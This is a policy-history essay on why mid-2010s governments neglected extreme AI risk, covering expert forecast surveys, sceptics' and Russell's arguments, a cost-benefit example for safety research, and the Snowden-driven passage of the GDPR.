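In June 1988 the scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. By the end of that year Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had spoken about the danger, and governments had created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In its first report, in 1990, the panel expected scientists to need a decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally in measurements. Governments nevertheless agreed on the framework convention on climate change in 1992, and more than 100 heads of state and government attended the summit in Rio de Janeiro where it opened for signature. Measured harm probably strengthened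 the case for the Paris agreement, but governments had signed a first treaty without conclusive measurements.

Leaders took up the slow danger of climate change while they were also dealing with urgent events. The Berlin Wall fell in 1989, a coalition went to war with Iraq in 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up while diplomats were negotiating the climate convention. The crises of 2015 are therefore not enough to explain why leaders did not take up another slow danger, AI risk.

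Scientific agreement and the official assessment body are better explanations. Scientists could not yet separate human warming from natural variation with confidence, but they understood how carbon dioxide traps heat and had measured its rise in the air since 1958. The IPCC gave their conclusions official standing, because governments nominated its experts and approved its summaries line by line. Ministers could still refuse to act, and many did, but they could hardly claim that the warning came from a few celebrities. The open letter on AI had distinguished signatories, but no government had asked for it or had to reply to it.

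The availability of remedies also affected which problems leaders took up. Governments already taxed fuel and regulated power stations, and their 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer gave climate negotiators a model. The first climate treaty was weak enough for most states to accept. Under the Paris Agreement, each country set its own emissions target, so leaders could sign without accepting a limit chosen by others. A summit on AI in 2015 would have had little to decide beyond research funding.

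Mass campaigning explains less about the first climate treaty, since the largest marches came much later. It may have made the Paris conference harder for leaders to ignore. The existing treaty best explains why they came that year, because governments had met in Durban in 2011 and set a 2015 deadline for a new agreement. But the treaty resulted from earlier attention, so it cannot explain why governments first took up climate change.

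Comparing AI and climate change in the same year is also somewhat unfair, because in 2015 the IPCC was 27 years old and *Superintelligence* had been out for little more than a year. *Crashing and Creeping*, a study of how issues reach the EU's agenda, contrasts bioterrorism, which arrived from above after a shock, with anti-smoking policy, which rose gradually from below. Climate change mostly took the slower route. AI had barely started on that route, and no shock had put it on the agenda from above.

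Greek debt, the refugees, phone charges, Cameron's referendum and the climate treaty each involved a decision that somebody with political power wanted leaders to make, often by a certain date. Only Greek debt and the refugees were urgent in the sense that harm was close, so the word "urgency" is misleading if it is meant in that sense. The crises of 2015 gave leaders less reason to look for new problems, and nobody had turned the warnings about AI into a decision they had to make.

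In October 2017, EU leaders wrote that Europe needed "a sense of urgency to address emerging trends", including AI, and asked the European Commission for a plan by early 2018. No AI catastrophe had occurred by then, but China had published its AI plan three months earlier, and European leaders were worried about falling behind.

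## The view that the evidence did not yet call for action

Most AI researchers who commented publicly in the mid-2010s thought that machines as capable as people were decades away, and some thought the talk of catastrophe was nonsense. A president or prime minister who took their advice could reasonably have left extreme AI risk alone, even with free time and no worries about voters. On this view, leaders judged the warnings about as well as anyone could have at the time. This is a strong defence of their refusal to plan around a date but a weaker one of doing almost nothing, because many of the researchers who expected a long wait also saw some chance of disaster and wanted more work on preventing it.

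### Two surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, first summarised the results in 2014, and published them in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The White House's science advisers knew of such work. In a passage that MIRI reprinted, they cited a survey in which half of the researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, which matches Müller and Bostrom's result.

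In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a larger group by writing to the researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015.

| | Müller and Bostrom | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time of survey | 2012–2013 | May–June 2016 |
| Replies | 170 of 549 (31%) | 352 of 1,634 (21%) |
| What the machine can do | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers |
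| Year by which it is 50% likely | 2040 | About 2061 |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome if it exists | 18% (average) | 5% (median) |

The last row compares unlike figures, since a few very worried people can pull up an average but hardly affect a median.

The earlier survey's results depended heavily on who answered. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended AGI conferences in Oxford and were committed to building it. On average they put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24 per cent. The 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors put it at 8 per cent, and their median date for human-level AI was 2050. They were probably the "most-cited living AI scientists" mentioned in the World Economic Forum's 2015 risk report. The Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already reported that such scientists strongly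 expected human-level AI this century but found it very difficult to say when.

The forecast dates varied with the wording of the question and the background of the respondent. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about machines doing every occupation instead of every task, the 50 per cent date moved from 45 years away to 122, though the two questions are almost the same. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. AI Impacts, a research group to which Grace belonged, noted that the forecasts were also later than those in earlier surveys, which had put the 50 per cent date between 2035 and 2050. The newer survey's stricter definition may explain some of the difference. Still, an official who read the surveys as they came out would have seen the expected date of human-level AI move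 further away.

Grace and colleagues also showed respondents an extract from Stuart Russell's argument about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent thought the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. But 63 per cent thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8 per cent thought it more valuable. This is the best evidence that leaders could wait, because most of these specialists accepted that there was a problem but thought work on it could be postponed. Yet 48 per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and only 12 per cent wanted less, though some of those who wanted more may have been thinking of nearer dangers.

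Neither survey team was neutral, since Bostrom was writing his book and said so in the invitation, and the Future of Life Institute supported the later survey. Grace and colleagues took more precautions. They kept the subject out of the invitation and compared people who replied with a sample of those who did not. The respondents had somewhat fewer citations and fewer years in the field. A third of respondents had given little or very little thought to when such machines might arrive.

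Expert opinion had also been unstable. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 per cent of 123 participants thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought they never would. Müller and Bostrom obtained these figures from the organisers. The 2006 and 2013 audiences differed, so the gap between their answers is only a rough guide to how opinion changed, but it gave officials a reason to distrust confident forecasts of any kind.

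### The sceptics' reasons

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known remark against the warnings when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that people cannot usefully address a problem so far ahead of its causes, and will have better tools when it is closer. That reasoning works for Mars, where crowding would build up slowly and visibly, but Bostrom feared that the danger from AI might emerge with much less warning.

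The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing recent progress in one part of AI with progress towards a machine that has intentions of its own. A Stanford panel similarly wrote in its September 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, that no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon or probably even possible. Brooks, Calo and Oren Etzioni all sat on the panel, so its report was not independent support for their views.

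Russell later answered several of these arguments in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He was surprised that AI researchers themselves were now calling such machines impossible. The writer Kevin Kelly had argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that, by the same reasoning, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans still have power over them.

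Etzioni tried to settle the matter with his own survey. In MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), he traced a run of alarming headlines to Musk and Hawking, and through them to Bostrom. He asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent "never".

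These answers did not support the title of Etzioni's article, because he had asked about timing, not danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so worried and unworried specialists could agree on the date and still disagree about what to do. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, they compared Etzioni's results with Müller and Bostrom's and found them similar, and Etzioni apologised.

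Calo doubted that the danger was real. He wrote that the machine in Bostrom's paperclip example is primitive enough to pursue a single arbitrary goal, yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. He thought this combination about as unlikely as a machine that deliberately sets out to rule the world. Bostrom had argued that skill at reaching goals is separate from the choice of goals, much as a chess program can beat every human without evaluating whether chess is worth playing. Nobody could test either claim in 2017, because no machine was capable enough.

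Even officials who fully accepted the sceptics' view of Bostrom had a reason to fund work on controlling AI, since some sceptics wanted the government to act on safety. In its comments to the White House, reprinted by MIRI, the AAAI said that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence and that false fears should not curtail research. But it also called for a new, publicly funded discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that officials consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings.

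AI researchers also had an interest in calmer discussion of AI. The AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery, another professional body, warned the White House that exaggerated hopes would lead to disappointment and then to a backlash against research. Specialists whom Galanos interviewed similarly feared that hype would make people expect or fear more than the specialists could deliver, though many admitted to exaggerating a little themselves to win funds. Officials had reason to allow for this interest, just as they had reason to allow for Bostrom's interest in the success of his book, though it doesn't make the sceptics wrong.

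### What Obama and Mnuchin said

Wired published its interview with President Obama online on 12 October 2016, according to MIT News, the same day his science advisers' report on AI appeared. In *Obama Reassures USA*, Crosbie quotes him as saying that his view of general AI came from talking to those advisers. He associated general AI with science fiction, including *The Matrix*, but thought it worth considering because it stretched people's imaginations.

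The Future of Humanity Institute reprinted the exchanges about superintelligence. Obama was more worried about specialised AI in the wrong hands than about superintelligence. He thought that if a computer could play Go, a program that maximised profits on the New York Stock Exchange was probably within sight, and its first owner could bring down the market. He also imagined a self-teaching program whose only task was to penetrate the nuclear codes. Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, said that a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years, but he thought it would take a dozen or two breakthroughs. When Ito said that people could watch for these breakthroughs, Obama replied that somebody just had to stay close to the power cord.

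Obama was joking, but the plan to watch and react assumes that people would notice the danger in time and still be able to switch the machine off, which Russell disputed. Obama's nuclear example also resembles Bostrom's paperclip machine, because in both a machine pursues one goal too well. Obama treated his example as a cybersecurity problem because he pictured an enemy setting the goal.

On 24 March 2017, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said AI would not take jobs for 50 to 100 years, a claim that is harder to defend. According to Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017), he was "not worried at all" about robots displacing people in the near future. The interviewer, Mike Allen, had suggested seven years, according to the exchange printed by GeekWire.

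Murray (2017), in *Give Mnuchin a Break*, watched the recording and concluded that Mnuchin was talking about human-like general AI, which many experts placed at least 50 years away. Mnuchin had also said twice that the country needed to invest in education and training. But he was discussing jobs, which narrower systems can also replace. On the same day, the consultancy PwC estimated that 38 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation by 2030. According to Engadget's *Treasury secretary doesn't see AI as a threat to jobs* (2017), Mnuchin did not count self-driving cars as AI because they used technology that already existed. If existing technology does not count as AI, no machine that replaces a worker today can prove the forecast wrong.

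Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, compared Mnuchin's views to climate change denial, a comparison Murray thought unfair. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, later drew parallels between doubts about AI risk and other kinds of scientific scepticism. The comparison with climate change denial is partly fair for jobs, because economists had begun to measure how automation affected them. Murray mentions a study that linked each additional robot to the loss of 6.2 American jobs between 1990 and 2007. The comparison is much weaker for extreme AI risk, because there were no such measurements and Ng and Etzioni were doubting a forecast.

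### Preparing before the date is known

Russell thought that human-level AI was probably decades away, but that governments and researchers could not wait for a firmer date. In May 2014 he, Hawking and two other physicists asked newspaper readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in a few decades. They argued that people would not simply wait for it. In an essay that November, Russell recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day.

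The Szilard story shows that an eminent specialist can be wrong about what is possible, but not that this happens often, and AI's history includes two periods in which the optimists were wrong. Russell's argument about lead time is better. If making a capable machine safe takes longer than building it, people who wait until they can see the machine coming will start work on safety too late.

Whether early work is worth paying for depends on its cost as well as on the probability of disaster. Suppose that several governments consider spending $1 billion over ten years on research into controlling advanced AI. That is slightly less than the US government spent on all unclassified AI research in 2015. The example makes four assumptions:

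- A catastrophe would cost $75 trillion, roughly the world's economic output in 2015. This is far too low for human extinction.
- The chance of such a catastrophe by about 2060 is 2.5 per cent. This is the median of 5 per cent from Grace and colleagues, halved because their respondents gave only an even chance that the machines would exist by then.
- Early research has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.
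- There is an 80 per cent chance that a clear warning would come early enough for later research to do the same job. Early research therefore helps only in the remaining 20 per cent of cases.

The expected benefit is $75 trillion × 0.025 × 0.01 × 0.2, or $3.75 billion, so the programme is worth its cost. With the other assumptions unchanged, it is worth its cost whenever the chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 150.

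Changing one assumption can reverse the result. If an official puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, the expected benefit of acting is $150 million, and the official should wait. An official who accepts the 2.5 per cent but is 99 per cent sure of a timely warning should also wait, because the benefit falls to about $190 million. If governments discount future losses by 3 per cent a year over 45 years, the original benefit falls to about $1 billion and neither choice is clearly better. Obama and Russell differed most over the warning. Obama expected people to see general AI coming, while Russell did not want to rely on that.

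More expensive measures need stronger assumptions to justify them. A moratorium on AGI research that cost $1 trillion in lost growth would have to bring nearly 270 times the benefit in the example. It might do so if the catastrophe were extinction and each of the world's 7.3 billion lives were valued at $3 million, well below the figure American regulators use. Sceptics consider this a fault in the method, because a large enough loss can justify almost any expense against almost any danger. Early action in 2015 was therefore much easier to justify when it meant research than when it meant bans.

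The 1 in 100 figure is the least certain, and it may be too high. The transformer dates from 2017, so nobody in 2015 could study the systems that later mattered most. But some of the problems, including several that Bostrom's institute had listed for the White House, did not depend on a particular design. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI told the White House that public funding could help researchers deal with such questions before serious problems occurred.

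### Celebrities, films and specialists

Officials may have neglected the risk partly because the most famous people warning of it were not AI researchers, and because the warning resembled the plot of several films. The computing association complained to the White House about "celebrity non-experts", and the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said that doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and school debating clubs. Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, had to explain that researchers' worries bore little relation to Hollywood films.

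Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’*, reports Musk's claim that he took the warning to Obama himself, using his only one-on-one meeting with him as president to urge AI regulation instead of promoting Tesla or SpaceX. Mollman adds that the two men had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015, but does not say that this was the meeting. The claim deserves some caution because Musk made it eight years after that dinner, when he was again calling for regulation and reportedly planning his own AI company. However, it fits Obama's remark to Wired about having spoken to people like Musk.

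In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that governments should regulate it before a disaster happened. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised to hear a call for regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk answered that the government should first learn about the subject. The request was modest, but the governors had little power over AI research, and the headlines were about the danger to civilisation. Within days, as Calo records, Brooks remarked that none of the people who raised such alarms worked in AI.

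Brooks's remark was unfair to Russell and some others. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists professors and respected industry scientists who had each made several strong statements about extreme AI risk or about superhuman machines arriving soon. The names were chosen to answer a sceptic's list, so they cannot show how common such views were. The surveys are better evidence. They suggest that many researchers saw a small chance of catastrophe but did not feel moved to speak about it, which left Musk and Hawking to raise the concern publicly.

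Officials also received the argument from sober sources. In November 2014, the annual report of Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, came with a chapter on existential risk from emerging technologies by Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, two of Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford. It reached the government within weeks of Musk's remark about summoning the demon, but had no association with celebrities or film robots. Messengers such as Musk probably made extreme AI risk easier to mock, but a more sober source was evidently not enough to make ministers act, since they did little about the subject in 2015.

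### Research instead of lobbying

The organisations that worked on extreme AI risk mostly asked governments for research money rather than laws. Soares advised the White House against "broad regulatory interventions". He argued that experts were very uncertain about AI's future and that AI research could save lives and solve social problems in the near term. He recommended technical research on safety and control and, in the longer run, incentives for designers to cooperate rather than race each other. The Future of Life Institute likewise asked for more funding for safety research.

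Like Musk, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, was an exception. He wrote in March 2015 that the United States and all other governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. But that December he and Musk announced OpenAI, and running their own laboratory became their main response to the danger.

The preference for research was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Nobody knew what a safety rule for AGI should require, and a research programme could be worthwhile even on assumptions far too weak to justify a ban. The organisations probably also wanted to keep AI researchers on their side, as the mild open letter of 2015 had done.

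This choice had a political drawback, because officials could conclude that they were not needed and that even the people most worried about AI wanted them to stay out of the way. In its comments to the White House, the Niskanen Center cited OpenAI as evidence that private companies and entrepreneurs were already ahead in thinking about AGI. It also quoted the Future of Life Institute's view that the best course was to support safety research and not to impede the technology.

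More lobbying might not have changed much. Four of these organisations had wanted a standing British commission on AI, and even the Commons committee's support did not persuade the government to create one. But that was only one attempt in one country, late in the period. Nobody made a sustained effort to get a law on extreme AI risk in 2014 or 2015, so we cannot know whether such an effort would have failed.

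### What officials could have known

No official in the mid-2010s could have known when human-level AI would arrive, which technique would lead to it, or whether Bostrom was right about how such a machine would behave, and specialists did not know either. In a later survey, which Campanella (2024) cites, nearly 3,000 experts gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047, about 14 years earlier than respondents had estimated in 2016. It would be unfair to blame ministers for missing a change that most machine-learning researchers also missed.

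From 2014, officials could read that some of the most-cited AI scientists put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent. AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 then gave them a clear example of a forecast that was too slow, as it came roughly ten years before many specialists had expected. The White House's advisers took in much of this, but only in the administration's last months.

Nick Jennings admitted to the Commons committee that scientists could not guarantee what a learning system would learn. He was talking about machines already in use, so ministers did not need a forecast of AGI to act on what he said. They declined to create the commission that might have followed it up.

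## How privacy came to lead digital policy

Doubts about superintelligence help explain why ministers left extreme AI risk alone, but not why so much of their digital work concerned personal data. Few heads of government had much to say about data protection in 2012. By 2016, the EU had adopted a general privacy law that allowed fines in the billions for the largest companies, and an American presidential candidate had called for a boycott of Apple over a locked iPhone. Edward Snowden's disclosures contributed a lot to this change, but the EU had drafted its law before he made them.

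### Digital policy before 2013

Before 2013, governments mostly treated the internet as a source of growth that needed faster connections and simpler rules for trade. In its Digital Agenda of May 2010, the European Commission aimed to give every European basic broadband by 2013 and a much faster connection by 2020. It also wanted half the population shopping online by 2015. A review of the EU's data protection rules was one of the plan's 101 actions. American regulators had published a national broadband plan two months earlier.

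Copyright caused the loudest public arguments. In January 2012 Wikipedia closed its English-language site for a day to protest two American bills against online piracy, and Congress dropped them. That July, after street protests in several countries, the European Parliament rejected an international treaty against counterfeiting and piracy by 478 votes to 39. Opponents objected partly because copyright owners might need to monitor what people did online. Some of them, such as the French group La Quadrature du Net, later campaigned over the GDPR.

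Privacy therefore overtook broadband, online trade and copyright on the digital agenda. It did not displace AI, which was not near the top.

### A draft law without a scandal

The EU adopted a general data protection law in 1995, but it was a directive, which each country had to turn into its own law, and the results varied. Critics accused Ireland, where several American technology companies had their European headquarters, of attracting investment with lenient enforcement. *The Politics of Datafication* (Hildén, 2019) reports that the Commission found wide differences between countries when it reviewed the directive in 2002. But the Commission took the first concrete steps towards a new law only in 2009, when social networks were common and cloud computing was spreading.

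By then, supporters of stricter rules were well placed within EU institutions. *Regulating the European data-driven economy* (Laurer and Seidl, 2021) traced the law's origins and concluded that existing institutions had prompted and shaped the draft. The 1995 directive had required every member state to have a data protection regulator, and these regulators met in a joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, which helped get a right to data protection into the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter became binding with the Lisbon Treaty in December 2009.

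The treaty gave the Commission a legal basis for a new law. It also made data protection a question of rights, which allowed the Commission's justice department to take over the subject from the officials responsible for the internal market and the information society. Viviane Reding, the justice commissioner, pushed the draft through the Commission. *Why and how does the regulation of emerging technologies occur* (Goyal, Howlett and Taeihagh, 2021) reports that several of the draft's new elements, including a duty to design products with data protection in mind, came from an opinion the regulators had written in 2009.

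Public pressure played little part in making privacy the leading issue in digital policy. In a Commission survey taken before the draft, two-thirds of internet users were concerned about releasing personal data, but about as many accepted it as part of modern life. Companies took far more interest than the public. Hildén counted 455 submissions to the Commission's consultations of 2009 and 2011, and trade associations and business networks were the largest group in both. Even so, the Commission's proposal was closer to what civil society groups had asked for.

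Reding presented the proposal on 25 January 2012. The law would apply directly in every member state and require companies to get people's explicit consent before collecting their data. It would let regulators fine a company up to 2 per cent of its worldwide income.

### The lobbying before June 2013

For the next 17 months the companies seemed to be winning. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) describes a campaign by people who knew Brussels well. Erika Mann, who had been a German member of the European Parliament for 15 years, led Facebook's team, and a former Commission official ran Google's Brussels office. The American ambassador to the EU warned that the law would slow trade, and an official from the US Department of Justice told members of the Parliament that it would make crime harder to fight.

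Members proposed 3,998 amendments to the bill, by Moulonguet's count. Some members copied wording directly from company documents. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the German Green who was steering the bill through the Parliament, told Le Monde that more than 80 per cent of the amendments suggested by outsiders came from companies, mainly from Silicon Valley. The civil liberties committee, which had main responsibility for the bill, postponed its vote until at least July 2013.

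Several governments also opposed the bill in the Council, where national ministers negotiate EU laws. Officials and campaigners whom Rossi interviewed that spring said Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom were among the fiercest opponents. On 29 May Albrecht said he feared that the Parliament would end up weakening existing law. Reding had proposed stronger protection, but on 6 June she told reporters that her "absolute red line" was the level already set by the 1995 directive.

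### What the Snowden disclosures changed

The night before, the first reports from Snowden's documents had revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting American telephone records. Within hours of Reding's remark, the Guardian and the Washington Post reported on PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, Apple and others. An NSA slide described the data as coming directly from the companies' servers, which the companies denied. Snowden wanted a long debate about surveillance, and he and the journalists he worked with released the material in stages over many months.

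The surveillance also affected heads of government personally. President Dilma Rousseff of Brazil postponed a state visit to Washington in September after reports that the NSA had intercepted her communications. In October, Angela Merkel telephoned President Obama about evidence that American agencies had been monitoring her mobile phone. EU leaders met the next day for a summit meant to focus on the digital economy, but the spying dominated it. In their conclusions, they called for the timely adoption of a strong data protection law. AI caused no similar dispute between leaders in the mid-2010s.

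Rossi measured the effect on the press by searching leading newspapers in the EU's five largest countries for articles on internet privacy or the GDPR published from January 2012 to March 2014. He found that the disclosures tripled the coverage. He explained the consequences with a theory from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, who argued that companies have most influence over subjects the public ignores. On those subjects, politicians rely on companies for expertise and see little risk in following their advice. When voters start to pay attention, politicians look for other advice and worry about appearing to serve a lobby.

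American companies had a further problem, according to *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* (Kalyanpur and Newman, 2019). Their money, expertise and connections had helped them while few people were watching, but once the public was paying attention, campaigners could present a well-connected foreign company as a threat to European self-government. Kalyanpur and Newman's summary for Good Authority (2018), a website where political scientists explain their research, adds that European companies suffered too, because they appeared to be allies or tools of the Americans.

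Reding and Albrecht used this to push for the data protection reform. In July 2013 Reding called PRISM a wake-up call and the reform Europe's answer to it. Members of the Parliament's main centre-right group, which had been receptive to the companies' arguments, asked for a clause in the law against NSA surveillance. In October the civil liberties committee approved a strict text by 48 votes to 1. (Rossi dates the vote to November, but the EU's data protection supervisor welcomed it in a statement on 22 October.) Albrecht told Time that the political groups had accepted his stricter amendments in only two hours.

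John Higgins, who ran the trade association DigitalEurope, complained that Reding was confusing two issues, since the disclosures concerned governments and her bill mostly concerned companies. He was largely right about the law, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The GDPR could limit what Facebook collected and sent abroad, but it could not stop a spy agency from tapping a cable. His complaint made little difference because the GDPR was the only large privacy bill already before the Parliament, so its supporters could offer it immediately as a response.

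### Separating the shock from other causes

Timing is the simplest evidence that Snowden mattered. In May 2013, Albrecht was already in charge of the bill, and the Lisbon Treaty had been in force for more than three years. Neither of these changed before October, so neither can explain on its own why the Parliament moved so quickly from wavering to near unanimity. Moulonguet nevertheless rates the roles of Albrecht and his committee above outside events, and a thesis by Janciute treats institutions as decisive, partly because of how they reacted to Snowden. These accounts are compatible with a large effect from the disclosures if the scandal and a politician like Albrecht were both necessary. *The four year battle for the protection of your data*, by the campaign group European Digital Rights, credits both Albrecht and the scandal.

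Laurer and Seidl attribute the drafting of the law up to 2012 to institutions and its survival afterwards to the disclosures. They studied the later period using discourse network analysis, which records who makes which arguments in public and links the people who agree. They found that the disclosures fundamentally changed both the arguments and the alliances. Policymakers had a new reason to keep their distance from business, and the dispute became partly about Europe's economic position relative to the United States.

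In the conference paper *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, Newman (2016) compared five main parts of the law with what business groups had requested in leaked position papers. Newman concluded that American companies have the least influence when public attention is high. One example in the later summary is the duty to tell people when their data has leaked. Many companies wanted to remove this duty, but the final law contains a strong version close to what European Digital Rights had recommended.

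Hildén found that public attention moved the Parliament but had no significant effect on the Council, which remained mostly aligned with business. If the disclosures had simply convinced politicians that privacy was important, they should have affected ministers in much the same way. Members of the Parliament voted in public and faced an election in May 2014, while ministers negotiated mostly in private. Publicity was not the only difference between the two, since governments also had domestic companies to protect, and some had intelligence services that cooperated with the NSA.

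The change was limited. Merkel, for example, began to call for stricter European privacy rules and criticised Britain for delaying the law, but in December 2013 an unnamed source told Der Spiegel that Germany itself was still holding up work on it in the Council.

The formal steps took more than six years from proposal to application.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2012 | The Commission proposes the law | |
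| October 2013 | The Parliament's civil liberties committee votes | 48 for, 1 against, 3 abstentions |
| 12 March 2014 | The full Parliament votes | 621 for, 10 against, 22 abstentions |
| 15 June 2015 | The Council agrees its position | Two of 28 countries opposed |
| 15 December 2015 | The three institutions reach a deal | After seven rounds of talks |
| 14 April 2016 | The Parliament gives final approval | No amendments |
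| 25 May 2018 | The law begins to apply | |

Hildén found the final text closer to the Council's version than to the Parliament's, and business had won on many points. The law still went further than the 1995 directive, and the maximum fine had doubled to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. The word "saved" in Rossi's title is therefore reasonable if it means that the disclosures kept the law from becoming much weaker. It's less certain that they kept it from failing altogether. The civil liberties committee had not yet voted when the disclosures appeared, so the evidence that it would have approved a weak text comes from the opinions of other committees and the fears of people such as Albrecht, who had reason to sound alarmed.

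The final talks on the GDPR ran from June to December 2015, while European leaders were dealing with Greek debt, refugees and the Paris attacks. The talks continued through these crises because the bill was already in the legislative process, where specialists in the three EU institutions could finish it with little help from the leaders.

### Two rulings from the EU's highest court

Court rulings also put privacy on the political agenda, and politicians could not easily postpone them. In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to Spain's data protection regulator because a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the sale of his property to pay debts. An adviser to the European Court of Justice recommended in June 2013 that it rule in Google's favour, but on 13 May 2014 the judges ruled against the company.

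In May 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine is responsible for the personal data in its results. On request, the search engine must remove links to information that is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date, unless the public has a stronger interest in finding it. The Spanish newspaper in the case could keep its notices about a man's past debts on its website. Google began removing links the following month, and Bing and Yahoo followed.

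The ruling gave the GDPR's supporters an answer to the companies and the parliamentary committee that had called the bill's "right to be forgotten" unworkable. Goyal and colleagues argue that the ruling made the bill more viable because it established legal principles and left less room for political bargaining. But it came two months after the Parliament's vote, so it could have influenced only the later negotiations.

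The second ruling followed directly from Snowden's disclosures. Under the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, American companies could receive Europeans' personal data if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles. European regulators disliked the agreement but lacked the power to stop it. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the NSA could read it. The regulator declined to investigate, and an Irish court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

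On 6 October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor agreement, which more than 4,000 companies relied on. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow counts the end of Safe Harbor and the adoption of the GDPR as consequences of Edward Snowden's disclosures. The link is easier to show for Safe Harbor, since Max Schrems based his complaint on the disclosures.

European regulators then gave the two governments until the end of January 2016 to find a solution, and officials announced a replacement, the Privacy Shield, on 2 February. A student's complaint had become an urgent task for the European Commission and the US Department of Commerce. Someone who feared that AI might one day escape human control could not have forced a decision this way, because none of their existing rights had been violated and no court could have struck anything down for them.

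### Why the policy window stayed open

By the autumn of 2013, privacy had something in each of Kingdon's three streams: problems, policies and politics. The public knew which companies were involved and that a leader's telephone had been tapped. The proposed remedy was a bill of 91 articles, much of it based on rules that European companies had been subject to since the 1990s. Regulators and campaigners supported the bill, as did a commissioner who had staked her reputation on it.

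Some industries also helped because they had a commercial interest in the new law. Telecommunications companies already had to follow stricter privacy rules than internet companies, and they wanted the law to remove the difference. The head of Deutsche Telekom said he did not want to push internet companies into regulation, but that if they stayed exempt, his company wanted to be exempt too. By contrast, hardly any company in 2015 could have gained an advantage over a rival from a law on extreme AI risk.

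Goyal and colleagues apply Kingdon's framework to the GDPR and add a fourth stream for technology. In their account, companies kept trying to separate the streams, for example by stressing what data could do for medical research or by calling the remedies impractical. Each time, an event or a well-placed person brought the streams back together. This account describes the law's history well, but it is not an independent test of the other explanations. They took their evidence mainly from news reports and earlier studies, including Rossi's and Laurer and Seidl's, and an analyst could describe any law that passes as the result of its streams meeting.

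A stricter test is whether the same scandal had the same effect in a country without the other conditions, and the United States comes close to being such a country.

### The American response

The disclosures were at least as prominent in the United States as in Europe. Obama had already proposed a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights" in February 2012, a month after Reding presented the GDPR. The United States had privacy laws for particular subjects, such as medical records, credit reports and children's use of the internet, but no general one. The White House published a draft bill in February 2015. Business groups thought it too strict, privacy campaigners thought it too weak, and Congress never voted on it.

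In June 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. This responded more directly to Snowden's revelations than the GDPR did, but it left companies free to collect almost as much data as before.

The companies came out of the affair in a stronger position at home than in Europe, where critics could treat Google and Facebook as foreign accomplices of the NSA. Rossi records that several of the largest companies launched a joint campaign to reform government surveillance in December 2013. In American debates, they could appear to be defending their customers against the state.

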